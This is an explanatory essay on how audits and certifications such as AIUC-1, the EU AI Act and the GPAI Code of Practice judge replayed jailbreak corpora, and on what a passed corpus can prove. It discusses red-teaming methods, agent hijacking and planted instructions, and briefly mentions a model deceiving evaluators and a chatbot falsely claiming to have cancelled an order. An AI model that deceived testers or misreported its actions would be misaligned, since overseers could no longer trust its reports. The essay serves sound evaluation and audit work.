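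AIUC appears to do more than that in practice. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear describes the process for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. AIUC models its simulated attacks on real incidents and may update the standard each quarter. It ran 5,835 tests on ElevenLabs' agents across 14 risk categories. Limebear doesn't report how many tests the agents failed or how many distinct attacks the total includes, so the total is weak evidence of how well the agents resist attacks.

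The certificate lasts 12 months. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, it remains valid only if technical tests take place at least every three months. A hosted model can change without notice between those tests. If this happens about once every 14 months, the average that Chauvin and colleagues estimated, the chance of such a change between two quarterly tests is roughly 19%. The change would not trigger the applicant's own pre-deployment tests, because the applicant would not know about it. Weekly replays would help fill this gap.

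AIUC has a commercial interest in the results. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders argue that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so each vendor decides what to submit for certification.

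AIUC warns that relying on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". A widely shared jailbreak corpus carries the same risk, because if many vendors tune their products to it, they could all pass and still be vulnerable to the same attacks missing from the corpus.

### Testing under the EU AI Act

Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance, then test their systems against them before release. The Act does not prescribe a list of prompts. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Standard Intelligence's *AI-Specific Threats* explains that the cybersecurity duty covers threats that traditional security frameworks miss, such as poisoned training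 data and inputs designed to mislead a model.

A replay fits Article 9 well if the company fixes its release rule in advance and the corpus reflects the system's purpose. For a recruitment system, the corpus would need to include test applications containing planted instructions. Article 15 is harder to satisfy, because replaying prompts is a poor way to detect tampering with the training data, and resistance to known attacks is only partial evidence of robustness.

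Providers now have longer to prepare. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026. In the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate apply from 2 August 2028.

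More detailed criteria may come from *prEN 18282* (iTeh Standards), a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity. It describes objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves a given security goal. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

A customer-support chatbot normally falls outside the Act's high-risk rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have required such chatbots to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, but these rules don't require jailbreak testing.

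Article 55 sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must include documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Replaying known attacks can show whether a provider has reduced a risk, but it is much less useful for identifying a new one.

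Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The article binds the companies that provide the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A business that only builds a support chatbot on one of those models does not have to do this testing.

### Open-ended testing in the Code of Practice

The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help model providers meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, not the products that other companies build on them.

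Several provisions of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) suit a fixed corpus. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) reports that evaluations must be reproducible. Signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing how well their safeguards work. A provider can do this partly by sending the same jailbreaks to each new version of its model.

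*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code. It describes a hypothetical developer that runs lighter evaluations at set points during development. Suggested points include each doubling of effective computing power, the end of each post-training phase, and just before the model receives new tools. METR says these evaluations could be automated, so replaying a fixed jailbreak corpus could be one of them. The developer also carries out a full risk assessment before release and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models. METR does not claim that the framework fully complies with the Code.

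The Code's other provisions require providers to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of each risk they identify. CSET's examples are benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people perform a harmful task. Signatories may use a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk, which a replay of known attacks cannot do, even if every attack fails.

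Appendix 3.2 of the Code also sets a standard for elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, and their methods must match the capabilities of the people who might misuse it. Testers might give the model more computing time or additional tools, fine-tune it, or improve the prompts.

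Replaying a stored list does not satisfy this rule, because it imitates an attacker who never revises an attack. CAISI's agent-hijacking tests showed that attacks written for a particular model can work far more often than existing ones.

Finally, the Code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, the limits of a model's capabilities and properties that nobody predicted. METR includes such testing in its example framework. A fixed corpus is unsuitable for this because its authors decide in advance what each prompt tests and what counts as a safe answer. Reviewers may still notice something unexpected. The support chatbot might refuse to reveal a customer's address, for example, but then claim to have cancelled their order. A judge that checks only for the address would pass that answer.

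Open-ended testing can meet the demand for reproducibility because only the findings need to be reproducible. Two red teams will rarely search in the same way, but a provider can replay each finding they record. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, released in October 2026, stresses reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. It divides red teaming into eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and remediation.

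### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have laws that apply to the largest developers of frontier AI. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three appears to prescribe a set of test prompts or a pass mark.

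A shared test set could still become important through the frameworks that developers publish. SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body adopted a public jailbreak benchmark, developers in California would have to address that standard in their frameworks. Until then, developers can largely choose their own tests, and the auditors in Illinois may have to decide how much weight to give a replay of a private corpus.

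## What an audit can conclude from a passed corpus

How much weight a replay deserves depends on what an auditor wants to conclude from it. Suppose the support company reports that its chatbot passed all 400 stored jailbreaks and therefore resists attack. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The company ran the test as it describes.
- The configuration it tested is the one its customers use.
- The judge was right about the answers.
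- The 400 prompts represent the attacks that matter.

Good records and a few checks can come close to establishing everything on this list except the representativeness of the prompts.

### Checking the run, the configuration and the judge

To check the run, the auditor can recompute the corpus hash, read the transcripts, and compare their number and dates with the model provider's bill. Running the test again gives stronger evidence. One new answer to each prompt costs about $18 in total, so there is little reason to rerun only a sample. The answers will vary, so one or two new failures don't prove the company lied.

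The configuration is easier to get wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of leading AI developers and warns about "configuration drift", in which changes to tools, filters or request routing make an audit's findings out of date. It also warns that an auditor may examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. The support company might test the chatbot on its website while its staff use a version that can issue refunds.

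An auditor can ask for a list of every version in use, compare the live instructions with the tested ones, and send some prompts through an ordinary customer account. The result is valid only until something important changes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to name the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

People can check the judge by reading answers. If the judge flags none of 400 answers and an auditor reads a random 100 without finding a violation, the other 300 could still contain up to about 10 violations (at 95% confidence). Reading all 400 takes less than seven hours and removes most of the doubt. The remaining doubt comes from disagreement between readers, so Bureau of AI's *How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result* recommends using at least two qualified graders and recording how often they agree.

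### Why records cannot show that the prompts are representative

Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another, unless a further assumption links the two. For example, a chatbot that passes a corpus of typed prompts could still fail almost every time against instructions hidden in documents. Better logs would not help, because the run contains no information about attacks it did not include.

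One could try to measure how closely a corpus resembles real attacks. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries were ordinary traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. A company could collect them from its own traffic, but the collection would include only the attacks it noticed.

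Attackers adapt whenever the system changes, so even a perfect sample of last month's attacks would not represent the ones people write after the next update.

Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Suppose the auditor accepts that the prompts are representative and independent, and wants to distinguish a chatbot that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 0.5% of the time. The ratio of the probabilities of a clean run is

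Λ = [(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005)]ⁿ

With 400 prompts, Λ is about 0.13, so a clean run shifts the odds towards the safer chatbot by a factor of 7.5. If the two failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.82 and a clean run barely changes the odds. A few hundred prompts can therefore give useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

Similar prompts weaken the evidence further. If the 400 prompts come from 40 templates, with ten prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, they provide only as much evidence as about 210 independent prompts.

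A pass also means little if a bad system would pass too. Kaur recommends running the same test on a system known to have the weakness, as a positive control. The support company already has such a control, because it replayed the corpus with its filters set only to record, and the old model gave 60 violating answers instead of 12. If a corpus produced no violations even without the filters blocking anything, an auditor would have no reason to think that corpus could detect a weak chatbot.

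A failed attack campaign is evidence of safety only if the campaign breaks unsafe systems more often than acceptable ones, so a high success rate against unsafe systems is not enough. In Kaur's example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a system, the odds that the system is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead broke 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would raise those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

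### What the record should contain

Bureau of AI's standard requires a test record, including one for a jailbreak corpus, to be complete enough that a third party could rerun the test from it alone.

| Part of the record | Contents | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Version, hash, and prompts added or removed since the last run, with reasons | Whether the company made the test easier |
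| Configuration | Model name, full instructions, guardrail versions and thresholds, tools, documents, sampling settings | Whether customers use the tested system |
| Run | Dates, number of answers per prompt, technical errors and retries | Whether any results are missing |
| Transcripts | Every prompt and answer, with each guardrail's decision | Whether the verdicts were right |
| Judge | Version, criteria, and error rates on this product's answers | How many violations the judge may have missed |
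| Failures | Each violation with its cause, owner, fix and retest | Whether the company repaired what it found |
| Pass mark | The threshold and the date someone approved it | Whether the company chose it before seeing the results |
| Gaps | Attack types, languages and product versions left out | How far the conclusion extends |

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors should check for a description of what changed since the previous version and for a retest after each fix. They should also check whether the testing evolves to cover new threats, which a company cannot show by replaying the same list for years.

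The record must also make clear what the company counted. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, where Anthropic reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt, the share of harmful answers could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

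A complete record supports a much more careful report. Here is a weak sentence about an invented result:

> Our chatbot passed a test of 400 jailbreaks and is secure against attack.

A defensible account of the same result might read:

> On 3 November 2026, we sent each of the 400 prompts in corpus version 3 to the live chatbot ten times and found no confirmed violations. The judge flagged 52 of the 4,000 answers, and two reviewers cleared them all. The reviewers also read 400 randomly chosen unflagged answers and found no violations, so the judge could have missed up to about 28. Four prompts that worked in September stopped working after a filter update. We have removed no prompts since then. We did not test attacks that unfold over several messages or attacks written for this version, and we cannot estimate how often new jailbreaks would work.

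The second version is less impressive, but a customer can use it to decide what else to ask for. It also shows that human reading now limits the claim more than the number of answers does.

### When the tested company sets the test

A company that picks the corpus, the judge and the pass mark can get a good result without falsifying anything. Suppose its chatbot gives violating answers to 20 of 400 prompts, a rate of 5%. One of the judges that MLCommons considered for its earlier benchmark missed 84.8% of violations. With that judge, the company would find about 3 violations, a rate of 0.75%, and the chatbot would pass if the pass mark were 1%.

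Each new jailbreak a company adds to its corpus makes the corpus harder for the next release to pass, so an honest company that keeps looking for weaknesses will report worse scores than a company that has stopped.

Bringing in an auditor doesn't remove these incentives if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 applicants choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. Brundage and colleagues say this arrangement has caused recurring problems in other industries. They call for research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026.

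Letting the auditor choose the prompts prevents the company from picking easy ones. A random 100 drawn from the company's own 400 could still be easy, because the company chose the 400. The auditor needs prompts from an outside source and enough knowledge of the product to test for failures such as leaked orders. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose the metrics and success criteria.

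Sealed prompts, like the held-out part of the company's own corpus, guard against tuning, but secrecy does not make a judge more accurate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps its attack prompts secret, along with its judge's component models and instructions. MLCommons retains the full evidence for authorised auditors, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations. MLCommons still withheld each system's results by type of harm because it could not give margins of error that reflected the judge's mistakes.

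The tested system has to receive the sealed prompts, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on them without the auditor's consent. Auditors can plant distinctive strings, called canaries, in the test to help detect later whether a model has trained on it.

The cheapest remedy is a rerun by a third party, which costs about $180 for ten answers per prompt, plus the time to read them. A rerun provides strong evidence that the company reported its run accurately, but it leaves every gap in the corpus untested.

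Even together, these measures do not show that the prompts represent future attacks. Testers who write new attacks for the system can at least show that a skilled person failed to break it within a given time. Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts the tester sends, because each prompt depends on earlier answers. Two teams that each start from scratch therefore provide more independent evidence than one team that sends twice as many prompts.

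### Scans and penetration tests for payment cards

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, has long required both routine checks and deliberate attacks. WithPCI's *Requirement 11* lists separate requirements for regularly identifying and addressing vulnerabilities and for regular penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) describes a scan as a way to identify weaknesses in systems and software. In *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, the Council's Kandyce Young explains that penetration testing complements scans but does not replace them. A company must pass an external scan by a Council-approved vendor at least once every three months. To pass, it must fix every vulnerability with a severity score of 4.0 or higher out of 10.

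According to SecurityMetrics' *PCI Requirement 11*, significant changes such as replacing a firewall or moving to a cloud host trigger both kinds of test. Many organisations struggle to decide which changes are significant.

Replaying a corpus resembles running a vulnerability scan, which suggests that rules for AI systems will need to require both replays and adaptive attacks. The comparison also supports replaying the corpus with the guardrails switched off. PCI DSS now requires internal scans to use privileged logins where systems allow it, because scans with only an outsider's access miss many vulnerabilities.

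A passed replay is weaker evidence than a passed vulnerability scan. Scanners look for recorded vulnerabilities that many organisations share and rate for severity, and researchers add new ones all the time, whereas a company's private corpus changes only when the company changes it. A software patch can also remove the flaw itself, while a fix for a jailbreak may stop only one wording of the attack.

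### Antivirus certification against known malware

Antivirus testing is a closer match, because for years products earned a certificate by detecting a known list of viruses. This list, the WildList, contained viruses that researchers had confirmed were spreading. Under older rules from Virus Bulletin, a publication that also tests security products, a product earned the VB100 award if it detected every sample on the list and raised no false alarms on clean files. The tests also included fresh malware, but those results did not count towards the award.

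The WildList had a weakness that a jailbreak corpus could easily share. Bontchev explained in *The WildList* that users mostly reported viruses their products could not handle. Alan Solomon, who ran an antivirus company, tested this by disabling his product's ability to remove Cascade, a virus that seemed to have died out. He soon received many reports of it. Cascade had still been spreading, but products had removed it so smoothly that nobody reported it. Old jailbreaks could also circulate unnoticed, which is another reason to keep them in the corpus.

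The companies being tested also supplied much of the list. Bontchev suspected that some companies avoided reporting viruses their own products missed. One virus had infected hundreds of sites, including many customers of two large vendors, but neither vendor had reported it.

By 2007, the WildList had fallen far behind new malware. In *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, Marx and Dessmann (2007) calculated that the list had gained an average of 13 samples a month since 1995, while their laboratory was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month. These figures exaggerate the gap because many of the files were variants of the same families. But the list excluded most Trojan horses, which made up 83% of newly discovered malware in the first half of 2007, and each edition described threats from 40 to 70 days earlier. Abrams (2007) reported almost unanimous agreement at an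 industry workshop that the list no longer measured how well a product protected users.

The list still had defenders. Virus Bulletin's *The wild WildList* (2007) argued that a clear standard had improved detection across products and encouraged companies to share samples. Products also failed often enough to support the case for testing. eWeek reported that 17 of 37 products, including ones from McAfee and Trend Micro, failed the VB100 test on one version of Windows Vista, though some may have failed only because of false alarms. WeLiveSecurity (2010) noted that most mainstream vendors had access to the samples behind the list, yet some had left the tests because they could not pass consistently.

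Virus Bulletin has since changed the test to use mainly threats it has recently seen, according to its *VB100 FAQs*. Vendors pay for the tests but cannot suppress a bad result from a public one, and an industry body regularly audits the testing. *VB100 for vendors* gives the current pass mark as 75% detection with at most 0.05% false alarms. Detecting 75% of recent threats can be harder than meeting the old 100% mark on a list of samples that vendors already had. Virus Bulletin's *AMTSO Test Plan VB 2026 Test Series* (2025) shows that the scheme is continuing, with published rules for evidence and disputes.

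The history of antivirus testing suggests that a shared jailbreak corpus would work as a minimum standard but fall behind new attacks unless someone kept updating it. The comparison is imperfect because recognising a virus file protects customers from every exact copy, and many viruses spread by copying themselves, but an attacker can reword a jailbreak in seconds. It is also usually easier to decide whether a product detected a file than whether a chatbot's answer broke a policy.

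Replays are still useful despite these objections. If jailbreaks published years ago still work on a chatbot, its owner has been negligent, and an auditor can discover this for less than $200 plus reading time. An auditor can also roughly compare companies that use the same corpus, judge and settings, which isn't possible when companies use private lists. Dated results show when a weakness appeared and how long the company took to fix it. After an incident, they can show whether the company already knew about the weakness.

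### Levels of assurance and reading a certificate

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. They developed the levels for frontier companies and call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, and some internal information | Obvious safety failures and dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000–600,000 |
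| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal records, staff interviews, and systems with safeguards removed | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, with authority to examine any concern | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Company-wide access, with tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Deliberate deception by a well-funded company | Several million dollars a year |

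The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, its authors considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Some co-authors work for organisations that carry out assessments, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in wider auditing, but the paper is frank about what each level would miss.

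A company's replay of its own corpus falls below AAL-1, where an outside auditor runs private tests and some red teaming. The record of that replay becomes more useful at AAL-2, where auditors reproduce a sample of the company's evaluations to check that it ran them as described. Higher levels mainly reduce the chance that the company has hidden something, but they do not make an old list of prompts more representative. Brundage and colleagues consider loosely structured red teaming essential for finding new weaknesses.

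An AAL-1 audit would cost at least as much as 1,600 replays, so it is unrealistic for most support chatbots. Customers are more likely to receive a certificate such as AIUC-1. Zeltser advises them to treat the report as useful evidence that someone tested the agent's controls, and to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the report refers only to "the agent", the certificate probably doesn't cover the version the customer will use.

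Zeltser also recommends examining the tests behind the safety and society sections of the standard, because documentation alone can satisfy some of those requirements. Customers should check for an ISO 42001 certificate, because it covers how the company manages AI and AIUC-1 does not. They should also ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit. For the support chatbot, a customer could ask which jailbreaks the testers used, how many worked, and whether the company has changed the model since.
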